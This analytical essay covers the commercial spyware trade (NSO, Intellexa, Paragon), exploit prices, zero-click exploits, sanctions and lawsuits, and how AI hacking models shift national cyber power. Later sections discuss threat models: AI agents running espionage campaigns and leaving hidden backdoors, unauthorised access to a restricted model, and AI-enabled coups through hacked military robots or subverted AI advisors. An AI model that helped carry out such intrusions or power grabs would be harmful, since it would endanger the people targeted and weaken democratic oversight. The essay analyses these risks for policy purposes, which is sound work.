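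## Companies that sell exploits to governments

A government without skilled hackers can pay a company to break into phones for it. The government doesn't need its own stockpile, and may never learn which flaws the company uses. Commercial spyware therefore falls between a secret kept by one state and a technology that has spread. Dozens of governments can use the exploits, but only a few firms know how to make them work.

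### From the researcher to the client

Spyware is a program that secretly copies a phone's messages, calls and location, or switches on its microphone, and sends the results to whoever planted it. An exploit gets it onto the phone. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) calls companies that sell the two together commercial surveillance vendors, and Google was tracking about 40 of them at the time. The best known are NSO Group (which makes Pegasus), Intellexa (Predator) and Paragon (Graphite), all founded by Israelis.

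The trade often starts when a researcher finds a flaw, writes an exploit for it, and sells the exploit either directly to a vendor or to a broker who resells it. The vendor combines the exploit with others into a chain, adds the spyware and the servers, and sells the package to a police force or intelligence agency, which chooses the targets. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries, including investors and holding companies as well as vendors. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade and largely invisible to regulators.

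Exploits are awkward to sell. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, an essay from the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) explains that buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it. Sellers have good reason to withhold it, since a buyer who has seen how it works may no longer need to buy it. An exploit can also lose its value during negotiations.

Vendors try to keep exploits out of their clients' hands, because a client that had the file could more easily study it or resell it. The client enters a phone number or sends a link, and a server that the vendor runs or maintains delivers the exploit to the phone. Filings in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO described the client's part as little more than typing in the number and pressing a button. This arrangement also lets the vendor replace the exploit for every client at once when a patch breaks it.

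A government that rents spyware gives up some secrecy in return, because the foreign company supplying it may learn whom the government spies on. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses leaked Intellexa material, including a 2023 training video in which a staff member connects to a client's live system. Stolen data went through a chain of machines that hid its destination, a server in the client's own country. But Intellexa appeared to have remote access to at least ten clients' systems, and the video showed records of a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan.

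Control of the servers also lets the vendor charge by the number of targets. Intellexa offered one client ten simultaneous infections of iPhones and Android phones for €8 million, according to Candid.Technology. Computer Weekly's *Dozens of surveillance companies are supplying spyware to governments, says Google* reports that most clients infect the same phone repeatedly instead of leaving the spyware on it, where somebody might find it, and that spyware that survives a restart costs extra. If the licence lasted a year and the client watched each phone for two weeks, it could spy on 260 people for about €31,000 each.

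### What a phone exploit costs

Published prices come from different stages of the trade, and most are offers:

| What is for sale | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone zero-click chain | Up to $7 million | Broker's current offer |
| Android zero-click chain | Up to $5 million | Broker's current offer |
| The same for iPhone, 2019 | Up to $2 million | Broker's offer |
| The same for Android, 2019 | Up to $2.5 million | Broker's offer |
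| Predator, ten phones at a time | €8 million | Vendor's proposal |
| Pegasus for Saudi Arabia | $55 million | Press report, anonymous sources |

ForkLog reports the current offers, and 9to5Mac reports the same top iPhone price from the broker Crowdfense. The 2019 figures are from a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the security team for EU institutions, and show what Zerodium, then the best-known broker, was offering. The top offer for an iPhone chain is now three and a half times what it was in 2019. ForkLog says that faster updates from Apple and Google had shortened the time that exploits keep working and made the brokers' business riskier.

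*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) warns against treating brokers' advertised offers as sales. Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought tools stolen from Trenchant, has advertised $20 million for a phone exploit, but a broker can attract attention with a price it seldom pays. The Saudi figure covers a whole spying system, so it is a poor guide to the value of one exploit.

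Apple competes with the brokers by paying researchers who report flaws to it. It offers up to $2 million for a zero-click exploit and says bonuses can raise that above $5 million (Schneier 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). The top broker still offers more. Some researchers will accept less from Apple because the sale is plainly legal and nobody will use their work to spy on a journalist.

### Infecting a phone without a click

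Early Pegasus attacks usually arrived as a text message with a link. They failed if the target ignored the link, and a suspicious target could pass it to an investigator. A zero-click exploit avoids both problems because the target doesn't have to do anything. Phones process some of what strangers send before the owner sees it, for example to prepare a picture for display. An error in the code that does this can let the sender take control of the phone.

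FORCEDENTRY was an NSO exploit of this kind. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, reported in *FORCEDENTRY* that they had found it on a Saudi activist's phone. To use it, a client needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. The phone received a message containing a file that looked like an animated picture but was another type of document. Apple's software identified files by their contents, so it passed this one to old code for reading scanned pages, and NSO had found an error in that code.

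The error let NSO change parts of the phone's memory but gave it no convenient way to run a program. Beer and Groß (2021), who analyzed the exploit at Google's Project Zero, found that NSO had arranged more than 70,000 simple image commands to work as a small computer, which then ran the next stage of the attack. They judged the exploit comparable to what only a handful of states had been thought capable of.

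Apple patched the flaw in September 2021, but NSO still had people who knew where to look for another. By 2023 it had a new zero-click exploit, BLASTPASS, which used a bug in the code for a different image format. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) notes how similar the two exploits seemed, though the analyst's first guess that they worked the same way internally turned out to be wrong.

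Zero-click exploits are scarce enough that some vendors operate without them. Intellexa's Predator spyware mostly relies on the target clicking a link, but the company has also developed a system that delivers the attack when the target simply sees an advertisement on an ordinary website. Amnesty International believes that Intellexa's clients could use this system by 2024.

### How many zero-days the vendors use

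Google's analysts discovered 25 zero-days in use during 2023 and attributed 20 of them to exploit vendors. They also held vendors responsible for 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have been used against Google's products since mid-2014, and thought the true number was almost certainly higher.

In their count for 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to vendors than to traditional state spies for the first time. They could attribute 42 of the year's 90 zero-days. Of these, 18 definitely or probably belonged to vendors and 15 to state groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Criminals accounted for the other nine. The firm attributions alone were 15 to vendors and 12 to state groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

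The vendors' lead of three is small, given that 48 zero-days have no known user. The count may also overstate the vendors' role because they mostly attack phones, where one infection can require three or more flaws. A state group that enters a company through its firewall may need only one. Firewalls and similar devices usually can't run security software, so investigators probably miss more of the attacks on them.

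Private firms supply a large share of the zero-days that are detected. Intellexa alone was behind at least 15 of the 70 that Google's analysts had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. A Google engineer told The Record that most vendors sell primarily to states. The labels "vendor" and "state" in these counts therefore describe who supplied the exploit, and the user may be a government in both cases.

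### A few hundred phones

Pegasus infected the phones of 22 people at El Faro, an investigative outlet that is El Salvador's leading critical newspaper. It was on one reporter's phone for 269 days. Whoever ordered the hacking damaged the newspaper by spying on only this small group. When El Faro published the findings in January 2022, its director said, "We lost all our sources the day we published."

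In Poland, Citizen Lab found that Pegasus users had hacked Senator Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages. In 2024 the country's new prosecutor general said that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people over about six years. Some were presumably ordinary criminal suspects. In the 2019 election, the governing party kept its majority in the lower house but lost the Senate, and nobody has shown how many votes the hacking changed.

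Officials are targets too. In 2022, the Spanish government announced that the phones of its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and its defence minister had been infected with Pegasus, but it did not say who was responsible.

Google found that Intellexa had sold its tools to at least eight governments, including those of Egypt, Greece, Serbia and Indonesia. In 2023, users of Intellexa's Predator spyware targeted the phone of an Egyptian politician who had just said he would run for president. In Greece, Predator users tried to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who soon afterwards became leader of an opposition party. The head of Greek intelligence and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in 2022 as the scandal grew, although the government denied using Predator.

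Paragon had presented itself as a careful vendor that sold only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp said it had warned about 90 people, including journalists and activists, that users of Paragon's Graphite spyware had targeted them. Citizen Lab later confirmed infections on the phones of two European journalists. An Italian parliamentary committee found that Italy's intelligence services had used Graphite, with legal authorisation, on migrant-rescue activists, but no evidence that they had used it on the editor of Fanpage, a news site critical of the government. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy.

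Spying on a few people can have large effects if they are well connected. An editor's phone can identify her sources, and a campaign manager's can reveal the candidate's plans. Even people who have never been targeted may, out of fear, stop talking to anyone who might have been. The buyer can achieve this strategic effect without its police force, let alone its economy, having to adopt much technology.

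However, most of the clearest cases concern governments and their domestic critics. A government has other advantages over its own citizens, such as police and compliant television stations that can use what the spyware collects. Without these, hacking the same phones would be less useful. A government can also lose some of what it gained if the spying is exposed, as happened in Greece.

The vendor's home state may also gain diplomatic power. NSO needs permission from Israel's defence ministry to export its Pegasus spyware. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel in key UN votes after getting access to it. The timing is only suggestive, but it makes sense that a state that controls the supply of something rare can ask for favours, and Israel could do so without revealing any flaws.

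### The vendors' defence

Vendors say that police and intelligence agencies use their tools to catch terrorists and serious criminals, and there is good evidence that some do. The Times reported that Mexican officials had used Pegasus to hunt for the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and that European investigators had used it against a child-abuse ring. The FBI paid $900,000 to Azimuth, a firm that later became part of Trenchant, to open the iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino attack.

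Encryption strengthens this defence. Green fears that governments will demand backdoors if exploitable bugs run out, and backdoors would expose more people than hacking one phone under a warrant.

The defence is much weaker on how vendors choose and supervise their clients. NSO says it assesses the risk that a buyer will violate human rights, yet its clients have repeatedly used Pegasus on journalists. María Luisa Aguilar Rodríguez, a Mexican human rights worker whose phone was targeted, accepts that the tools may have a legitimate purpose where institutions can control them, but objects that vendors also sell them where institutions can't. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, responded to the leaks in December 2025 through a lawyer, who wrote that Dilian had committed no crime and operated no cyber system "in Greece or anywhere else".

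Outsiders can't tell what share of the targets were legitimate, because governments rarely name the criminals they catch this way and investigators mainly examine the phones of activists and reporters. Even a low rate of abuse could do a lot of political damage if the victims were a country's few independent editors.

### Blacklists, lawsuits and a code of practice

In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that severely restricts American companies from doing business with listed companies. The listing made it harder for NSO to buy technology and raise money, but did not stop it from selling Pegasus. NSO was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). A group of US investors had bought control of the company in 2025.

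The US Treasury went further against Intellexa in 2024, imposing financial sanctions on Dilian and several companies, but Predator remained in use. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a link that Amnesty International traced to Predator, which was not previously known to have been used in Pakistan. That December, Google warned the owners of several hundred accounts, in countries including Angola and Tajikistan, that Predator's users had probably targeted them. Later that month, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

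In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages in its lawsuit against NSO over attacks on about 1,400 users in 2019. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the award excessive and cut it to about $4 million that October, but she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced award is less than a broker now offers for one iPhone exploit, so the ban may have been the more serious penalty.

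In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, accused NSO of breaking the ban by sending people malicious links. Meta's investigator had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled those NSO had used for testing. In October Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt because the evidence was not "clear and convincing" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had withheld details of its methods, fearing that vendors would learn how to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

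Like attackers, defenders have secrets that lose value when revealed. A company that can't reveal how it caught an exploit vendor may be unable to enforce a judgment it has already won against that vendor.

Britain and France have tried to restrain the buyers through the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and civil society groups that began in February 2024. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed its voluntary code of practice, which calls for legal controls on the use of commercial hacking tools, oversight of vendors and help for victims. Italy and Greece have taken part, which could mean that the process reaches the right governments or that joining demands little of them. Israel, where much of the industry began, did not endorse the code.

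The US government has both bought commercial spyware and restricted its use. The FBI bought a licence for Pegasus in 2019, for testing, and says it never used the spyware in an investigation. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangered national security or that foreign governments had misused. The immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, and the administration paused the contract to check that it complied with the ban. Paragon had an American owner by the time the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, several months after the Italian scandal.

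These measures have made business harder for notorious vendors but have done less to reduce the number of buyers. Governments that want the tools for themselves have a reason not to restrict the trade too tightly.

### What AI does to the trade

A simple calculation shows why governments share a vendor and what might make them stop. If an exploit chain costs C and lasts L years, and n clients share it, each client's share of the yearly cost is

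C / (nL).

At $7 million for an exploit chain that lasts a year, ten clients sharing it through a vendor pay $700,000 each, while a government buying alone pays the full $7 million. If AI helps Apple find the flaws and each chain lasts only three months, each of the ten clients pays $2.8 million a year and the lone buyer pays $28 million. Shorter exploit lifespans alone would therefore make governments more dependent on vendors.

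But if AI also cuts the cost of a new chain to $100,000, a government working alone would spend $400,000 a year even with the shorter life, and might prefer to keep its targets secret from a foreign company. Sharing also makes exposure more likely. If each user has a 5% chance of exposing the chain in a year, a chain with one user has a 95% chance of staying secret that year, and a chain with ten has about a 60% chance.

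There is little sign so far that governments have stopped using vendors. d'Antoine suggests that some customers may believe they now have a shortcut to all the exploits they need, but names none that has stopped buying. The NSA uses Mythos Preview, but it already had its own hackers, so it isn't a good example of a government replacing vendors with AI. In Irregular's tests of current products, GPT-6 Astra solved nothing in the hardest category. A government would also need delivery servers, spyware that works on each new phone, and people to maintain both, although AI could help program the servers and spyware.

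AI might make it easier for new vendors to enter the market. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that an AI agent made by a small company, Hacktron, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and that attackers were using the flaw within four days of its publication. A less scrupulous start-up could have sold it. But phones are harder targets, and this year's growth in attacks has come mostly from N-days, which are flaws that are already public. That growth pattern is some evidence against a rush of new suppliers, though it would not include any whose exploits have gone undetected.

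Exploits can spread to more vendors even without AI. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a Google analysis quoted on Apple's developer forum, describes an iPhone exploit chain that several vendors and suspected state groups had used since November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. An AI company would have to make phone exploits very cheaply to compete with sellers who can share a single exploit.

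The evidence best fits the third possibility, that the flaws vendors depend on are getting harder to find and keep. Browser flaws fell below 10% of the zero-days Google detected in 2025. Charrier and colleagues took this as a sign that stronger defences were working, though they also thought attackers had become better at hiding. Amnesty International reports that true zero-click attacks are becoming more expensive and difficult. But most of this began before AI was good at finding flaws in phones. Apple and Google had been strengthening their products for years, and Crowdfense was already offering $7 million in 2024.

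d'Antoine expects AI to push in the same direction. Many of the best exploit writers now work for Anthropic and OpenAI, and she argues that the models they help to train will be strongest on the popular products they know best. These are also the products vendors most need to break. She calls an exploit in such a product a "half-day", because its maker doesn't know about it yet but the buyer has to assume that an AI model will soon find it. Her firm sells offensive research, so she has an interest in what customers believe about the market, but a warning that the goods may spoil is hardly a sales pitch.

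A vendor that relies on one purchased exploit chain could fail if a patch breaks it and a replacement costs millions. NSO and Intellexa, however, have replaced theirs many times. As phones become harder to hack, there may therefore be fewer vendors and higher prices, and clients may be able to afford to watch only their most important targets.

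## Whether cyber power needs broad adoption

Governments that rented Pegasus or Predator could spy on editors and opposition leaders without changing how their economies worked. That gives some support to premise 5, that a secret stockpile confers power without broad adoption of AI. But being able to read a few dozen phones is only a modest power. The term "broad adoption" is also vague, because it is unclear who has to adopt what.

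### Who has to adopt what

Broad adoption usually means that the holder's own society uses a technology in its factories, schools and offices. A stockpile of vulnerabilities does not directly require this. Stuxnet, for example, would have worked just as well if most American offices had not used computers.

Using a stockpile requires some adoption inside the holder's own agencies. Somebody has to run the model, judge its findings, carry out the operation and get the results to an official who can act on them. Even the NSA, which has many hackers, reportedly had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers helping it adapt Mythos. Other parts of government may be slower. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Defense Department doesn't need a wake-up call about AI and only has "to get out of bed". An agency that takes two years to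 approve a new tool could lose a seven-month lead before it begins using the tool.

Cyber power depends most on adoption by the target, which must rely on the vulnerable software for something important. Iran was vulnerable because it had put digital controllers on its centrifuges and cameras on Tehran's streets. When a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, the blackout lasted only hours because staff could still operate the grid by hand.

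A stockpile should therefore be most useful against rich, heavily computerised countries, which also tend to have the best defenders. If the holder is also such a country, it is exposed to many of the same flaws.

### Theories of technology and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has studied diffusion, the spread of innovations through national economies. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his work in *AI as Normal Technology*, countries differ greatly in their capacity for diffusion, and this difference has a major effect on their growth and overall power. On this view, an exploit is a poor source of national power because it makes nobody more productive. A country can use one to deprive a rival of something or to steal the rival's designs. But a country that steals the plans for a better jet engine still needs engineers and factories that can build it, so the benefit of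 even successful industrial spying depends on diffusion.

Ding's theory is about the long run, though, and a government might want an exploit for a war next month. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, is more relevant to that case because it examines the money and organisational change that a military innovation requires. Jim Mitre of RAND cites the book in his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), to support the point that being able to adopt a technology usually matters more than inventing it. This seems to be true of cyber commands, since many of them lack people and procedures more than they lack software flaws to exploit.

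AI could weaken this obstacle by doing the work of some of those people. But if a government can run cyber operations with a model and twenty staff, so can its rivals once they have a similar model. The easier a capability is to use without broad adoption, the sooner other states are likely to have it.

Ding also wrote *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) with Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. It asks which goods deserve attention from the top of government. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises their answer as a formula:

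strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization.

An externality is an effect on people other than the buyer and seller, so markets tend to neglect it. Nationalization here means how far those effects stay within one country, so a good is less strategic if its benefits spread easily to other countries. Because the terms are multiplied together, a low value for any one lowers the whole result.

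Suppose an agency finds a flaw in Linux. If it discloses the flaw, other people benefit greatly, but rivals benefit as much as the agency's own country, so nationalization is low. If it keeps the flaw secret, only the agency benefits, and the main effect on everyone else is that their servers stay exposed. A single exploit therefore doesn't score well either way, however important its target.

The ability to find flaws before anyone else scores better than a stockpile, because a country can use it to protect its own systems first. Ding and Dafoe think AI is strategic mainly as infrastructure that many other activities build on. They add that the military dynamics of AI vary by application, and that an early lead may be most self-reinforcing in complex weapon systems that have to integrate AI. A stockpile is not very self-reinforcing, because its exploits go out of date and owning a hundred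 of them doesn't make the next one much easier to find, unless the holder uses them to steal source code.

All of these theories allow for a large but brief advantage. An advantage is temporary if it ends when the rival patches its systems or gets a similar model. It is decisive if it settles a particular contest, such as a war or a struggle for office, before the advantage ends. It is lasting if the holder still benefits after the rival has caught up. A temporary advantage can be decisive, and the strongest claims that cyber power does not need broad adoption depend on that possibility.

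### A first strike that prevents retaliation

Mitre's testimony draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asks senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model might find and exploit flaws so well that its holder could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left a rival completely unable to strike back by cyber means. The phrase is borrowed from Cold War plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could launch them.

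For this to work, the model has to arrive suddenly enough that the rival has nothing comparable. The holder also has to know which machines the rival would retaliate with, have a way into them, and disable nearly all of them at about the same time.

That last condition is very hard to meet. If the rival has 20 separate hacking units and the holder has a 95% chance of disabling each, it disables all 20 only 36% of the time. The odds are better if the units share software with the same flaw, but hackers can replace their equipment cheaply. The rival may also have planted code in the holder's power stations years earlier, as Volt Typhoon seems to have prepared to do, and could have programmed it to act unless somebody regularly sent a signal to stop it.

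The claim also covers only cyber retaliation. A country that can no longer hack back still has missiles and perhaps nuclear weapons. A splendid first cyber strike could help at the start of a conventional war, as the Americans seem to have hoped when Cyber Command acted first against Iran in 2026. But it would be decisive by itself only if the rival had no other way to hurt the attacker, or was afraid to use one.

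Mitre says AGI *might* make the strike possible, and he raises adoption as a separate problem in the same testimony. The two ideas are compatible if the sudden "wonder weapon" is an exception to the usual rule about military innovation. He also warns that belief in such a weapon could be as dangerous as the weapon. A rival that wrongly thought the holder had one might attack first.

### Hacking as a way to seize power

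In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a holder that wants power over its own country. They argue that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons research. They think this access would be dangerous even if the government and the armed forces had not adopted any AI.

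The argument first requires such AI to exist. One or a few developers must then get well ahead, whether because of rising costs, government centralisation or AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. If that happened, a four-month lead would be enormous. Finally, leaders inside the project must be able to keep the best models from their own colleagues, which becomes easier once AI has replaced the researchers who would otherwise need access.

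In the one of their scenarios that relies most on hacking, someone breaks into autonomous military robots and uses some of them to impose martial law. Davidson and colleagues say today's militaries don't have enough autonomous systems for this. The attacker needs the country's army to adopt robots, ideally ones that share the same flaws because one developer's AI designed most of them, but doesn't need the country's offices to adopt AI. This scenario therefore also depends on target adoption, but the target is the attacker's own state.

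A coup is less demanding than a first strike in one respect, because it may succeed without control of every unit. If an attacker has a 50% chance of taking over each of 20 robot units, it has about one chance in a million of getting all of them, but a 99% chance of getting at least five. Five may be enough if the rest don't intervene. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. The attacker might also disable some units that it couldn't control.

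They describe other ways hacking could help plotters seize power. A president might hack critical infrastructure, blame a foreign power and claim emergency powers. Officers might break into the AI system that advises the armed forces and have it tell everyone that a coup had already succeeded. In each case, secret exploits give the plotters an opportunity, and their existing office or rank lets them use it. An outsider who hacked the same infrastructure could not claim emergency powers.

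A forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, claims that Mythos already makes AI-enabled coups more plausible, because a smaller group can attack important infrastructure quickly and with less expertise. Mythos probably does make the attack itself easier, but a group that can disrupt a capital for a day still has to persuade soldiers and civil servants to obey it afterwards. Davidson and colleagues' main claims are about much more capable AI, which could replace those people.

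### How long anyone could keep the lead to themselves

Anthropic's partners didn't keep their head start with Mythos Preview for long in 2026. The May edition of O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available, and that some people were calling it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". Mythos Preview was still better at writing exploits, but its lead was only a few months. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, also relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor, despite Anthropic's restriction on access.

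Models that anyone can download are further behind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that they trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in 2025. It finds that the gap has since narrowed on some measures, but warns that this doesn't show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best open model in June and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. No model had finished it before April.

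The remaining gap seems to be mostly in sustaining long operations and recovering from setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that closed models lead more in these skills than in basic knowledge.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. A holder with a 5.7-month lead over its rival could therefore do tasks about twice as long, and one with a year's lead could do tasks about four times as long.

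But the rival can make up some of this by spending more. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process up to ten million tokens (small pieces of text) on tasks it had failed, the length of tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual rate of progress, new models would have taken about ten months to achieve that gain. The holder can spend more too, so this helps the rival most when the holder is a small group with a limited budget.

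These measurements are evidence against anyone now having the kind of lead that Davidson and colleagues fear, but they don't rule out someone gaining one later. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a Glance*, the index of their essays. If they were right, the feedback that might produce a runaway lead hadn't started, but two case studies are weak evidence about abilities that change every few months.

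### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can skip slow adoption, but argue that defenders can use the same tools, often more effectively because they have deeper access to their own systems. In 2025 the pair pointed to Google, which had added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses to test open-source software.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the question in May 2026, after Mythos, in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on whether AI risks justify extraordinary government intervention. They point out that automated tools have for years searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these tools mostly strengthened defence even though anyone could download them. They ask why language models should be different. They admit that the earlier transition was rough, and that for a period 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping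 sites. This time, they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

Their remedy is resilience, which means making shocks less likely to do harm and limiting the harm they do. Hospitals and small agencies would get AI-assisted security testing, and rewards for finding flaws would extend beyond technology companies' products. The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models in a few hands. They think this would delay well-funded adversaries by only a few months and leave society relying on a single barrier. It also concentrates power. If everyone depends on the same few models, a flaw in one affects everyone, much as worms spread through Windows in the 2000s.

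Davidson and colleagues, who worry about much more extreme AI, partly agree. They recommend sharing strong models with several independent groups and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Both proposals would make a secret stockpile less useful.

The comparison with earlier tools is weaker than it looks because those tools were public, whereas a stockpiler's model might not be. If it were private, defenders wouldn't have "the same tools" until someone else built a comparable model. Mythos Preview also found flaws in code that automated testing had run millions of times, which suggests society hadn't already absorbed most of the change.

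A bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that, by their own theory of slow adoption, a hospital that wants to defend itself with AI would face delays that its attacker escapes. They partly acknowledge this when they write that resilience requires action from many more people than nonproliferation does, and that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming.

Defence doesn't always need every defender to adopt AI. When Microsoft searches Windows with a good model and fixes a flaw, a school that has never used Mythos benefits once its computers update. Schneier on Security reports that Microsoft patched 570 vulnerabilities in one month and about 620 in the next, each a record at the time, and calls this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. So Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest for software with a rich, attentive maker and automatic updates, and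 weakest for a hospital's own network and old machinery, where somebody local has to do the work.

### Fifty leaders' phones

Suppose a government uses one exploit chain for current phones on fifty foreign leaders. It needs a small team, a few analysts who understand the politics, and targets who carry the phones. It doesn't need AI, since it could buy the chain for several million dollars.

The government would learn what the leaders privately think and how far they would go in a negotiation. How long this lasted would depend mainly on how many phones it infected. If each phone has a 0.2% chance a month of exposing the exploit chain, infecting fifty phones would have a 30% chance of going undetected for a year. With ten phones the chance would be 79%, so the government might do better to target only the ten most useful leaders.

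Premise 3, that the flaws stay secret, matters most here. The advantage is temporary, but it could decide a single negotiation, and a treaty signed on favorable terms would outlast the exploit. The advantage wouldn't give the government any way to defeat the fifty countries.

### A thousand exploits and no operators

A holder with a thousand working exploits and nobody to use them gains very little. It could sell them, give them to an ally, disclose them or threaten people with them, though the threats would not be very convincing. While it keeps them, it has to guard a stockpile that is attractive to thieves.

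The holder of a stockpile could recruit hackers, but the stockpile would shrink while it trained them. If training took two years, a stockpile of 1,000 exploits would fall to 640 if the holder lost 20% of them each year, or to 40 if it lost 80%.

Premise 4, that a small organisation can turn flaws into strategic effects, fails in this case, so the size of the stockpile hardly matters. A frontier developer that kept its backlog but had no spies or navy would be in roughly this position. The states with the best operators, meanwhile, may have little use for a thousand more exploits. Lawfare says that elite attackers often already have plenty of flaws available, including zero-days, and that deception matters far more to them.

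### A thousand exploits and AI agents

AI agents could replace many of the missing operators. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which publicly available models solved every hacking puzzle they were given, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and people did little except restart programs that had frozen. Puzzles have no defenders, but agents have also done well in real intrusions. They did 80–90% of the work in the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025.

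The holder could now spy on thousands of organisations at once, and having many exploits would finally be useful. Suppose there are 10,000 targets and each use of an exploit has a 1% chance of exposing it. A single exploit used on all of them would almost certainly be exposed within the first few hundred attempts. If the holder instead used each of a thousand exploits on ten different targets, it could expect to lose about 96 of them. This assumes that the exploits suit the targets and that catching one agent doesn't help defenders recognise the others. Agents running the same model may well behave alike, in which case the losses would be much higher.

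The gain would again be largest in espionage, and it might outlast the exploits because an agent can leave behind a hidden way back in. Intruders such as Volt Typhoon have kept access for years. But the lead in agents would probably last months, after which the rival could do the same to the holder.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and AI now supplies much of what that premise requires. It is less clear whether the result could be decisive. On ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, discussed whether the war in Ukraine would change if Ukraine had Mythos and Russia didn't. Ukraine would probably learn a great deal about Russian plans and could disrupt railways or fuel supplies for a while. But Ukraine itself recovered from several Russian cyberattacks within hours or days and kept fighting. Having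 such a model when the enemy doesn't seems more likely to help an army win a battle it could already fight than to win a war without an army.

### A target that patches within a day

Installing every patch within a day protects a target from a stockpiled flaw only after someone other than the stockpiler has found the flaw and the software's maker has fixed it.

If the software's maker needs two weeks to write a patch, as Log4j's developers did for Log4Shell, an exploit's usable life after its first use would be roughly as follows.

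| Time until somebody notices | Life if patching takes 43 days | Life if patching takes one day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 59 days | 17 days | 71% |
| 30 days | 87 days | 45 days | 48% |
| 312 days | 369 days | 327 days | 11% |

The 43 days are Verizon's median for flaws already under attack, while the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitraş found lasted 312 days on average. Fast patching is therefore an excellent defence against noisy attacks on many victims but a poor one against quiet spying. A holder facing a country that patches quickly would do best to spy on a few phones, as in the first case.

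Fast patching helps more if software makers are also searching hard for flaws, because the target then gets fixes for every flaw they find, including ones the stockpiler hasn't used yet. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that each further flaw in a program is harder to find than the last. It notes that Mythos found one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, not a thousand. If the argument is right, defenders who search first leave little for attackers who get a strong model later. It doesn't apply to a stockpiler who had the strong model before the defenders did.

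Layered defences also work against unknown flaws. Mythos Preview failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable Linux flaws it had found. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* considers this one of the most important findings for defenders, because the defences held without anyone needing to know about those flaws.

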